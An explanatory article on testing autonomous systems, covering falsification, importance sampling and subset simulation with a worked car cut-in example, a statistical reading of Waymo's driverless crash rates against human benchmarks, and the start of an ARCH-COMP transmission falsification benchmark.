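# Sampling-based falsification and failure-probability estimation for testing learned autonomous systems

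## Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

Sampling-based failure analysis means testing a system by running it many times, usually in a simulator, under conditions that a tester draws at random or picks with a search algorithm. Engineers use it for systems too complicated to prove safe from their design, such as driving software, aircraft collision-avoidance logic and controllers built on neural networks. Most of the mathematics is older than these systems. Physicists developed Monte Carlo simulation, the estimation of a quantity from random samples, to study the diffusion of neutrons. Structural engineers later adapted it to estimate how likely an earthquake was to bring down a building or a bridge, as Zuev (2015) recounts in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*.

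*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews these methods for autonomous vehicles and aircraft. It contrasts them with formal verification, which can prove that a system has no failures but scales poorly to large systems because it must consider every possible execution. Black-box testing can't provide that proof, but it only requires that the tester can run the system. The survey divides the work into three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Later work still uses this division. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships, and the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, MIT Press, 2026) covers falsification and failure probability before formal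 methods.

### A car, a cut-in and a noisy sensor

Suppose a car's driving software must react when another car cuts in from the next lane. If a tester is looking for failures in that software, it is the *system under test*. The tester treats it as a black box, which means they can run it and watch what the car does but don't use its internals. A neural network with millions of weights counts as a black box even if its design is fully open, because reading the weights does not help the tester.

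A *disturbance* is whatever the tester varies. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab give sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather as examples. In the cut-in, the disturbance is the error in the car's distance sensor. The sensor reports the gap to the other car ten times a second for five seconds, so one disturbance is a list of fifty errors. The *base distribution* gives the probability of each list in ordinary use. Here the errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. In real projects, testers build the base distribution from recorded data or expert judgement.

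A *specification* is a precise statement of required behaviour, in this case that the two cars never touch. A run that violates it is a *failure*. Engineers often write specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time. A program can then compute the *robustness* of a run, which measures how far the run was from violating the specification and is negative if it did violate it. For the cut-in, robustness can be the closest distance between the cars during the run, with overlap counted as negative distance.

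To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the software brakes according to the average of the first ten readings and ignores the other forty. With a perfect sensor, the cars come within 0.63 metres of each other, and each centimetre by which the average overstates the gap reduces that distance by a centimetre. The car therefore crashes when the average error exceeds 0.63 metres. An average of ten independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.5/√10, about 0.158 metres, so 0.63 metres is four standard deviations. The average error in units of its own standard deviation, X, follows a standard normal distribution, and the car crashes when X is above 4. The tester doesn't know any of this and sees only the fifty input numbers and the resulting robustness value.

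### Three tasks

*Falsification* is the search for any disturbance that makes the system fail, whatever its probability. In the cut-in, setting all fifty errors to 3 metres would cause a failure. Each error is six standard deviations from the mean and no driver will ever meet the combination, but the run is a valid counterexample. Search algorithms usually find one by lowering the robustness from run to run. Corso and colleagues sort these algorithms into optimisation, path planning and reinforcement learning, according to how much information each needs about the state of the simulation.

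The *most likely failure* is the failing run with the highest probability density under the base distribution. With independent normal errors, the density falls as the sum of the squared errors grows, so the most likely failure has the smallest sum that still causes a crash, which here is ten errors of just over 0.63 metres followed by forty of zero. Its density is e⁻⁸ (about 1/3,000) times that of a run with no errors. For the run with fifty 3-metre errors, the ratio is e⁻⁹⁰⁰. A search can look for likely failures by rewarding low robustness until it finds a crash and high density after that, or by combining the two in one score.

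The *failure probability*, p, is the total probability of all failing runs under the base distribution. For the cut-in, p is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4, which is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 32,000 cut-ins. For many autonomous systems, eliminating every failure is impossible, so the decision to accept or certify the system depends on p.

### Counting failures

*Crude Monte Carlo* is the simplest way to estimate p. The tester draws n disturbances from the base distribution, runs the system on each, and divides the number of failures by n.

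The error of this estimate follows from a short calculation. Let I equal 1 when a run fails and 0 when it does not. The mean of I is p. Since I² = I, its variance is p − p², which is p(1 − p), and averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n. The *relative error*, meaning the standard error of the estimate divided by the true probability, is therefore

√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(pn)).

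When p is small, the relative error is close to 1/√(pn), where pn is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or about 100/p runs. For the cut-in, that is 3.2 million simulations. Owen (2018) calculates in *Monte Carlo* that a probability of one in a billion would require about 100 billion runs.

Each of those runs is a full simulation of the car and everything around it. For this reason, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, call direct sampling (crude Monte Carlo) often impractical. But its accuracy depends only on p and n, an advantage that Beck and Zuev (2015) stress in *Rare Event Simulation*. The number of sensor errors doesn't matter, and the set of failing disturbances can have any shape, even a fractal one.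 None of the more sophisticated methods has this advantage, and engineers often use crude Monte Carlo to check them on problems where failures are common enough.

### When no run fails

If all n runs pass, the estimate of p is zero and so is its estimated standard error, which is plainly too optimistic. A better statement comes from asking how large p could be without making the clean record surprising. Independent runs with failure probability p all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

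p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the failure probability p were larger than 3/n, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in n tests. So 3/n is the 95% upper limit on p, and for a thousand cut-ins without a failure, that limit is 0.3%.

A Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same limit. Beck and Zuev start from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before testing, and obtain a Beta distribution for p after the runs. With no failures in n runs, the probability that p exceeds some value x is (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹, and the 95% limit is 3/(n + 1). Corso and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which is looser and bounds the chance of p being at least p₀ by 2e^(−2np₀²). Setting that bound to 5% gives a limit of 1.36/√n. After 10,000 runs without a failure, this limit is 1.4%, compared with 0.03% from the 3/n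 rule. Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it holds for any bounded quantity and does not use the fact that outcomes vary little between runs when failures are rare. Because the limits can differ this much, it is worth checking which bound a safety argument uses.

| Failure probability | Clean runs needed to put the 95% limit there | Runs needed to measure it to 10%, if it is the true value |
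|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

Showing that a failure is rarer than some target takes about a thirtieth as many runs as measuring how often it happens. But a system is likely to pass only if its failure probability is well below the target. If the target is one in a million and the system's true failure probability is exactly that, it has a 5% chance of completing 3 million runs without a failure. If it is ten times safer, the chance is e⁻⁰·³, about 74%.

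The limit also holds only if the runs are independent draws from the base distribution. A falsification algorithm chooses each attempt based on earlier ones and need not follow that distribution, so even a thousand attempts without a failure put no limit on p. The 3/n rule therefore doesn't settle what the Stanford AI Lab researchers list as an open problem, which is how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failure.

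### Importance sampling

In the cut-in, crude Monte Carlo produces nearly 32,000 safe runs for each crash. With *importance sampling*, the tester instead draws disturbances from a *proposal distribution* that makes failures more common, then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution.

Write b(x) for the density of disturbance x under the base distribution and q(x) for its density under the proposal, and let I(x) be 1 if x causes a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

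p = ∫ I(x) b(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [b(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The second step only multiplies and divides by q(x), but it turns an average over the base distribution into an average over the proposal. The ratio w(x) = b(x)/q(x) is the *importance weight*. To estimate p, the tester draws x₁, …, xₙ from the proposal, adds up the weights of the runs that failed, and divides by n:

estimate = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ).

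By the identity each term has expected value p, and so does their average, for any n. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

The one condition is that the proposal must give positive density to every failing disturbance that has positive density under the base distribution. Otherwise, the estimate omits the failures that the proposal cannot sample and converges to a value that is too low, however many runs the tester adds. A proposal can also meet this condition but give far too little probability to failures that matter. This problem, called under-coverage, is harder to notice.

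How much importance sampling saves depends on q. The variance of the estimate is the mean of I(x)w(x)² under the proposal, minus p², all divided by n. It vanishes if every draw fails and every weight equals p, which happens for

q*(x) = I(x) b(x) / p.

This ideal proposal is the base distribution restricted to failures and rescaled to add up to 1. A single run from it would give p exactly. Testers can't use it directly, because its formula contains the unknown p and drawing from it would require knowing which disturbances cause failures. Practical methods approximate it. The cross-entropy method, for example, starts from a family of simple distributions and adjusts the parameters over several rounds.

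The most likely failure is a natural place to start because the ideal proposal distribution peaks there. Knowing its approximate location is often enough because, as *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* points out, random samples drawn around it also capture the contribution of nearby failures.

In the cut-in, the most likely failure has ten errors of 0.63 metres. The tester can therefore add 0.63 metres to each of the first ten errors and leave the rest unchanged. X now follows a normal distribution centred at 4, still with standard deviation 1, and half of all runs end in a crash. The weight is e^(8 − 4X), so a crash at X = 4 counts as 0.00034 of a failure and a crash at X = 5 as 0.0000061. The weighted average over many runs is close to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

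Under this proposal, the mean of I(x)w(x)² is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is e¹⁶ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 8. Since p² is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁹, the variance of a single run divided by p² is about 5.5 − 1 = 4.5. Estimating p with a relative error of 10%, which is 0.01 when squared, therefore requires 4.5/0.01 = 450 runs. Crude sampling requires 3.2 million, about seven thousand times as many.

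Outside toy problems nobody can do this calculation in advance, and testers judge a proposal by the weights it produces. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the number of weights in the sum if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the others. The squared relative error of the estimate is about 1/m − 1/n, where m is the effective sample size computed over the failing runs only and n is the total number of runs. The 450 cut-ins contain about 225 crashes, with an effective sample size of about 82, and 1/82 − 1/450 is about 0.01, as expected.

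Testers often compute the effective sample size over all the runs instead of only the failing ones. Owen cautions that this version treats the weights as fixed, when they are linked to the outcomes. In the cut-in example, the link is strong enough to make the result misleading. The effective sample size over all 450 runs is only a few, but the estimate is still fine because the largest weights belong to runs with X well below 4, where the car is safe and the weight is multiplied by zero. Both versions can also be too optimistic, because neither accounts for a group of failures that no run has reached.

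Importance sampling works poorly in high dimensions. The tester in the example knew to shift only the first ten errors. Suppose they had shifted all fifty by 0.63 metres to be safe. Just as many cars would crash, because the software ignores the last forty readings. But each needless shift multiplies the mean square of the weights by e¹·⁶. Forty of them multiply it by e⁶⁴, so the same accuracy would take more than 10²⁷ times as many runs.

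Owen shows something similar on a project-planning problem. Ten tasks have random durations, the whole project takes 18 days on average, and the aim is to estimate how often it takes more than 70. Making every task four times as long on average gave an effective sample size of 4.9 from 10,000 runs, with 43% of the total weight on a single run. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date, and used 200,000 runs. The estimated probability was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ (coincidentally the same as for the cut-in), with a relative error of about 1% and a variance about 1,200 times smaller than with crude sampling. When the system is a black box, the tester doesn't have this knowledge of what depends on what. Delecki and colleagues judge that earlier importance sampling methods do not scale to systems that make many sequential decisions over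 a long period.

Drawing a fixed share of the runs from the base distribution prevents the weights from becoming too large. If the share is a tenth, the mixture density is at least a tenth of the base density everywhere, so no weight can exceed 10. However, most of the runs in that tenth will be uneventful.

### Multilevel splitting

Twenty heads in a row has a probability of about one in a million. We can work this out without millions of tosses by multiplying together the probabilities of each head, which are all one half. *Multilevel splitting* applies the same idea to failures. Engineers call one widely used form of it *subset simulation*.

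Suppose the carmaker improves the software so that with a perfect sensor the cars stay 0.75 metres apart. A crash now takes an X above 4.75, and p is one in a million. Let F₁ be the event that the closest distance falls below 55 centimetres, and F₂ to F₅ the same for 38, 26, 16 and 8 centimetres. F₆ is contact. Every run in F₆ is also in F₅, every run in F₅ is in F₄, and so on down. The conditional probability P(F₂ | F₁) is P(F₂)/P(F₁), and likewise for the later pairs, so that in the product

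p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F₆ | F₅)

everything cancels except P(F₆). With these distances each of the six factors is 0.1, a probability that a thousand runs can estimate well.

The tester does not need to know the distances beforehand. The procedure finds them:

1. Draw 1,000 disturbances from the base distribution and run the system on each.
2. Sort the runs by robustness and keep the worst 100. The robustness value that separates them from the rest becomes the first threshold, so the first factor is 0.1 by construction.
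3. Starting from those 100, generate a new population of 1,000 that follows the base distribution restricted to runs beyond the threshold.
4. Sort again, keep the worst 100, and repeat until at least a tenth of the population fails outright. The share that fails is the last factor.

The third step is the difficult one and requires a Markov chain, a random walk in which each new disturbance modifies the previous one. Zuev's version proposes a small random change to each sensor error in turn. It accepts each change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new base density to the old one, or with certainty if that ratio is above 1. If the resulting list of errors no longer takes the cars past the threshold, the chain keeps the old list and counts it again. These rules leave the restricted base distribution unchanged, so since the surviving 100 disturbances already follow it, everything the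 chain generates from them does too.

The accuracy is easiest to estimate if all the runs are assumed to be independent. By the crude Monte Carlo formula, each factor then has a squared relative error of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. When independent estimates with small errors are multiplied, their squared relative errors approximately add, which gives 0.054 for six factors. The square root is 0.23, so after 6,000 runs the tester has estimated the one-in-a-million probability with a relative error of about 23%. Crude Monte Carlo would need 18.5 million runs for the same accuracy, and 6,000 runs would have a 99.4% chance of producing no crash.

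The true error is larger because the runs are not independent. Each disturbance in a chain resembles the one before it, and is identical to it when a proposed change is rejected, so a thousand such runs carry less information than a thousand independent ones. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations (2020)* gives the standard correction, which multiplies the squared relative error of each level by 1 + γ. Here γ measures the correlation along the chains and is zero at the first level, which uses ordinary random draws. If γ is 2 at the other five levels, the total squared relative error becomes 0.009 + 5 × 0.027 = 0.144, and the relative error rises from 23% to 38%.

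The levels also depend on one another, since each population is generated from the survivors of the previous one. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, use the simple sum and note that it ignores this dependence. In the extreme case where the errors of all six levels are perfectly correlated, they add directly to 57%, even without correlation within the chains.

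Testers can reduce the correlation by tuning the size of the random changes. The chain often rejects large changes, and small ones barely move it. Zuev recommends a size at which the chain accepts between 30% and 50% of its candidates, and reports that 0.1 is close to the best value for the level probability. In one of Zuev's test problems, with a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰, a single application of the method used 9,100 samples and returned 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. That 58% error would be large for most measurements, but it is a good result for a probability that crude sampling would need a trillion runs to estimate to within 10%.

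Multilevel splitting uses a robustness measure to guide the search toward failures. The standard algorithm assumes that the intermediate events come to resemble the failure event as the thresholds tighten, so a measure that misranks mild runs can steer the whole population away from the failures that matter. In discussions of subset simulation reported in *From Research to Practice* (2026), people who test driving systems in industry said they already use similar techniques and named scenarios with many dimensions as the key limitation.

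### From a failure to a rate, and what the rate depends on

A crash found by a search proves that the system can crash, but it does not show how often, because the search was looking for crashes. The share of failing runs in a search is not the failure rate either. Under the shifted proposal, half the cut-ins end in a crash, and the runs must be weighted to recover the rate of one in 32,000. Falsification tools also tend to keep finding the kind of failure they found first. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common falsification tools usually cover a limited portion of the failure space.

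Knowing the most likely failure isn't enough to determine the failure rate. The original car crashes whenever X is above 4. Suppose another car has a bug that makes it crash only when X is between 4 and 4.01. Both cars have the same most likely failure, with the same density, but the first crashes 24 times as often because p depends on how wide the range of failing values around that point is, as well as on how high the density is.

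An estimate of p depends on the assumed base distribution. If the sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.55 metres instead of 0.5, the original car crashes about once in 7,000 cut-ins, more than four times as often as estimated. The assumption that errors are independent matters more. Rain or a dirty lens can push successive readings in the same direction, and a correlation of 0.1 between the errors makes crashes nearly sixty times as frequent as estimated, about one in 540 cut-ins. If all ten readings share a single error, the car crashes in a tenth of all cut-ins.

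A tester who learns of such a change may not have to start over. The base density enters the estimate only through the weights, so stored runs can be reweighted to estimate the failure probability under a new base distribution, provided it is close enough to the proposal that a few runs do not end up with most of the weight. But someone first has to notice that the noise model was wrong, and more simulation will not reveal this. The simulator draws its sensor errors from that model, so even a hundred million more runs would only make the estimate more precise under the wrong noise model.

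## What 271 million driverless miles can show about crash rates

Testing on public roads needs no model of sensor noise or other drivers' behaviour, because the disturbances are real. Waymo, the robotaxi company, publishes its crashes and mileage. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven gives a crude Monte Carlo estimate of the crash rate, with miles in place of simulated runs.

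On its Safety Impact Data Hub, Waymo compares its rates with those of human drivers for three kinds of crash. The comparison includes every crash of each kind, whoever was at fault.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
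| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages on the hub. Waymo reports a 94.82% reduction in serious crashes, or 55 fewer crashes. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives 58 expected crashes, so 3 occurred. The same calculation for each city gives one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

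### The human benchmark

Most of the work in this comparison is estimating the human crash rate. Waymo starts from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways, and weights each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. The benchmark for serious crashes depends heavily on location, at 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.

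Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, the human mileage total includes both cars' miles, so the crash count must include both cars. Crashes in police records involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting each crash once would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the any-injury benchmark for human drivers to compensate. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The other two benchmarks have no such correction, which if anything favours the human drivers. Waymo no longer compares its rate of minor-damage crashes with that of human drivers. NHTSA relaxed its reporting rules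 for damage-only crashes in June 2025, and Waymo (2025) explained that no human data set uses the same threshold.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison, using crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counting only crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. The reduction for injury crashes was 81%, close to Waymo's figure. For all police-reportable crashes, the results ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

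The fleets still differ in a way that affects the injury figures, because some driverless cars are empty and have no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. Human drivers' crashes injure someone more often than driverless cars' crashes do, and Jang attributes about 42% of that gap to empty cars. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes deploying an airbag have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. That answers the objection well for crash rates, but the same cars would probably injure more people if they carried a passenger on every mile.

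### How much three crashes can tell

If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is μ, the probability of exactly k crashes is e^(−μ)μᵏ/k!. Waymo uses this distribution to put exact 95% intervals around its rates. For a count of three, the upper limit is the value of μ at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

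e^(−μ)(1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025, which gives μ = 8.8.

The lower limit is 0.62, the expected number of serious crashes at which three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by the mileage gives a rate between 0.23 and 3.2 serious crashes per 100 million miles, so the upper limit is 14 times the lower one. For the 183 injury crashes, the interval is much narrower in proportion, from 157 to 212 crashes.

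The comparison with human drivers is much more certain than the rate itself. At the human rate, the same miles would have produced 58 serious crashes, and the chance of three or fewer would have been about 2 × 10⁻²¹. Even the upper limit of 8.8 is 85% below 58, and the lower limit is 99% below it. Waymo advertises "20x fewer" serious crashes, but three crashes are consistent with anything from about 7 to about 94 times fewer.

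These percentages treat the human rate as known exactly. Waymo's own intervals for the reduction also allow for chance in the human count. Suppose Waymo cars crash at rate λ over m miles and human drivers at rate λ₀ over M miles. Given the total number of crashes, each one involves a Waymo with probability

π = λm/(λm + λ₀M),

so the number of Waymo crashes is binomial. The Clopper-Pearson method finds an exact interval for π in the same way as above, by cutting off 2.5% in each tail, and solving the equation for λ/λ₀ turns it into an interval for the ratio of the rates. In practice the human count adds almost no uncertainty. Waymo tried different human mileages with an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, and the interval hardly changed once human drivers had more than 100 million miles. The real benchmark for that comparison had 17.8 billion.

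To reverse the result, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high, or Waymo would have to have missed about 40 serious crashes. Smaller errors are quite possible, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report does, and marks the status as "unknown" when it can't get the report in time. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, in the Phoenix area, and its driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to the federal filing in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The hub's figures allow for only one serious crash around Phoenix, which seems to be a fatal one in nearby Tempe, so the Scottsdale crash is probably missing. Adding it would raise the estimated rate by a third, but would move the interval for the reduction only from 85–99% to 82–98%.

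### Deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles that would take. Its benchmark is the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher.

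Waymo's total is only 4 million miles short of that, but its record includes at least two fatal crashes. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, an SUV ran at high speed into a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco in January 2025, killing one person. An empty Waymo was at the front of the line. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another car then ran over the motorcyclist and fled, according to Boing Boing's *waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in tempe arizona* (2025). Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles give an exact interval of 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. The human rate lies well inside that interval, so the record doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are involved in more or fewer deaths than human-driven cars.

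The comparison should include these two crashes, even though another driver hit the Waymo from behind in both. The human rate includes people who died because someone else drove into them, so leaving out such deaths only for Waymo would bias the comparison. Without the two crashes, the 95% limit would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, also object that the human benchmark counts people killed, while a fleet's record counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes. The benchmark also changes over time, from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 and 1.20 in 2024.

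Kalra and Paddock's larger figures are for a fleet that does have fatal crashes. Measuring a rate of 1.09 to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles. For the number of miles n needed to show that a fleet with death rate λ is safer than human drivers with rate λ₀, they use

n = λ[(1.645 + z)/(λ₀ − λ)]²,

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and z depends on the chance of success the tester wants. For a fleet that is 20% safer, an even chance of success (z = 0) takes 5 billion miles, and an 80% chance (z = 0.842) takes 11 billion. The difference between the rates appears squared in the denominator, so small improvements are extremely expensive to demonstrate. For a fleet that is 5% safer, the figure is 215 billion miles.

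A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a contribution to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls this calculation silly because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Waymo's pace is between these two. Its fleet had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take more than fifty years.

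A large improvement is much easier to show. If the true death rate is 80% below the human rate, in line with the reduction in injury crashes, a fleet would need to drive about 580 million miles. This figure comes from an exact Poisson calculation, because the formula above is unreliable for so few deaths. Human drivers would cause an average of 6.3 deaths over that distance, so a fleet with two or fewer would show a difference at 95% confidence. A fleet that is 80% safer would have an 87% chance of meeting that limit. Waymo could reach 580 million miles about a year and a half after June 2026, but it has already had the two deaths that the limit allows.

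### What prior evidence adds

Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, accepts Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but thinks their question is unrealistic. In the message Jones was replying to, he points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many safety precautions. The useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

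Strigini, Zhao and colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference*. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a full prior distribution over the possible failure rates, which nobody can really justify. The conservative version requires only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the car is at least ten times safer than a human driver". Of all the priors that fit this statement, it uses the one that leads to the lowest final confidence.

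Take that statement as an example, with the goal of showing that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε a tenth of it. For a record with no deaths, the least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at ε, the worst rate the statement allows, and the other 10% just above p, where a clean record is hardest to distinguish from safety. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is

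0.9e^(−εn)/[0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn)].

Confidence reaches 95% after 76 million miles, compared with 275 million when the mileage is the only evidence. If the engineers were only 50% sure to begin with, they would need 300 million miles. Most of the final confidence therefore comes from the prior evidence, and a weak prior does not reduce the driving needed. Strigini and Bev Littlewood reached a similar conclusion about airliners in 1993. For a target of one accident in a billion flying hours, the limited flying before certification added almost nothing to the engineers' existing confidence.

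For Waymo, the prior confidence could come partly from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Whether these results justify being 90% sure of a tenfold improvement is a matter of judgement and depends on how realistic the simulator is.

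Two deaths in 271.3 million miles are about seven times as likely at the human rate as at a tenth of it, so with the same two-point prior they reduce the confidence from 90% to 56%. That prior is no longer the worst case. Another prior could put 90% on a rate of zero, and a single death would rule that rate out and leave no confidence. To continue, the assessors would have to assume a lower limit, above zero, on the car's death rate.

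### Whether the miles are comparable

All of these calculations assume that each mile is drawn from the same distribution, with the same car in the same conditions. Strigini concedes that this is normally false but still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because a claim that the data can't support even under ideal assumptions is certainly too strong.

Waymo pools the miles from every version of its software because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work at Waymo, acknowledge that an all-time total may not describe the version now on the road. They suggest also reporting results for each version, or for a rolling window of recent miles, although this would widen the intervals.

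There may be little crash evidence for any one version of the software. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and finished on 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The fleet was driving about 550,000 miles a day, so the new version accounts for at most 8 million of the 271.3 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.7 serious crashes in 8 million miles, and would have none nearly one time in five. Most of the software presumably stayed the same, so the older miles are still relevant, but nobody can tell from the mileage how relevant.

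A new version may also fail to fix what the old one got wrong. Waymo updated its fleet in November 2025 because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into the update because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The crash rate does not include cases where a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

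The roads Waymo drives on also change. Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo first tested in parts of San Francisco where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, it drove a mix of streets where the human crash rate was more than 30% above that average. Waymo's benchmark corrects for these changes in location but not for the time of day, even though crashes are more common late at night. None of its five cities gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow.

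Waymo also starts with few miles in each new city. The hub shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles without one. Human drivers would average about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of none. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate there is 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. The evidence that Waymo has fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta comes almost entirely from the other cities.

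The comparison excludes freeways because the benchmarks cover only surface streets. Fortune reported in November 2026 that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several entered a construction closure, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. This was more than four months after the whole fleet had received software meant to keep it out of construction zones. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so the incident would not have changed any of the three crash counts. But it is a reason to doubt that failures are independent. All of Waymo's cars run similar software, so one unusual road layout can cause several of them to fail on the same day, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. If crashes cluster in this way, the Poisson intervals are too narrow.

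## Searching for a rule violation in a car transmission model

Waymo's mileage contains only the failures that ordinary traffic produced, but in a simulator a tester can choose inputs to search for failures. Teams that build tools for this search compare them every year in the ARCH-COMP competition, which has had a falsification category since 2017. One of its benchmarks is a model of a car with a four-speed automatic transmission, which is simple enough to follow a search by hand. The model is not a learned system, but testers also use the same tools to look for failures in neural-network controllers.

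The car starts at rest, and the tester controls the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325). The simulator returns the car's speed, the engine speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) and the gear. There is no base distribution, so any input within these limits that breaks the rule counts as a success, however odd the driving. Researchers compare tools by how often they succeed and how few simulations they need.

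### Turning a rule into a number

The simplest rule, AT1, is that the speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. In signal temporal logic (STL) it reads

G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120).

G stands for "globally", meaning at every moment in the interval. Its counterpart F, "eventually", means at some moment in the interval. An STL rule combines comparisons between signals and numbers using G, F, "and", "or" and "not". The robustness, ρ, follows the same structure:

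- For a comparison written as h ≥ 0, ρ is the value of h. Here h is 120 − speed.
- For "not A", ρ is −ρ(A).
- For "A and B", ρ is the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B). For "A or B", it is the larger.
- For G, ρ is the minimum over the interval. For F, it is the maximum.

For the speed rule this gives

ρ = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 20 of (120 − speed(t)) = 120 − (top speed in the first 20 seconds).

A search also needs a finite list of numbers to vary. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) sets the throttle at seven evenly spaced control points over 50 seconds and the brake at three, with smooth curves in between. Falsification then minimises ρ over these ten numbers until it drops below zero.

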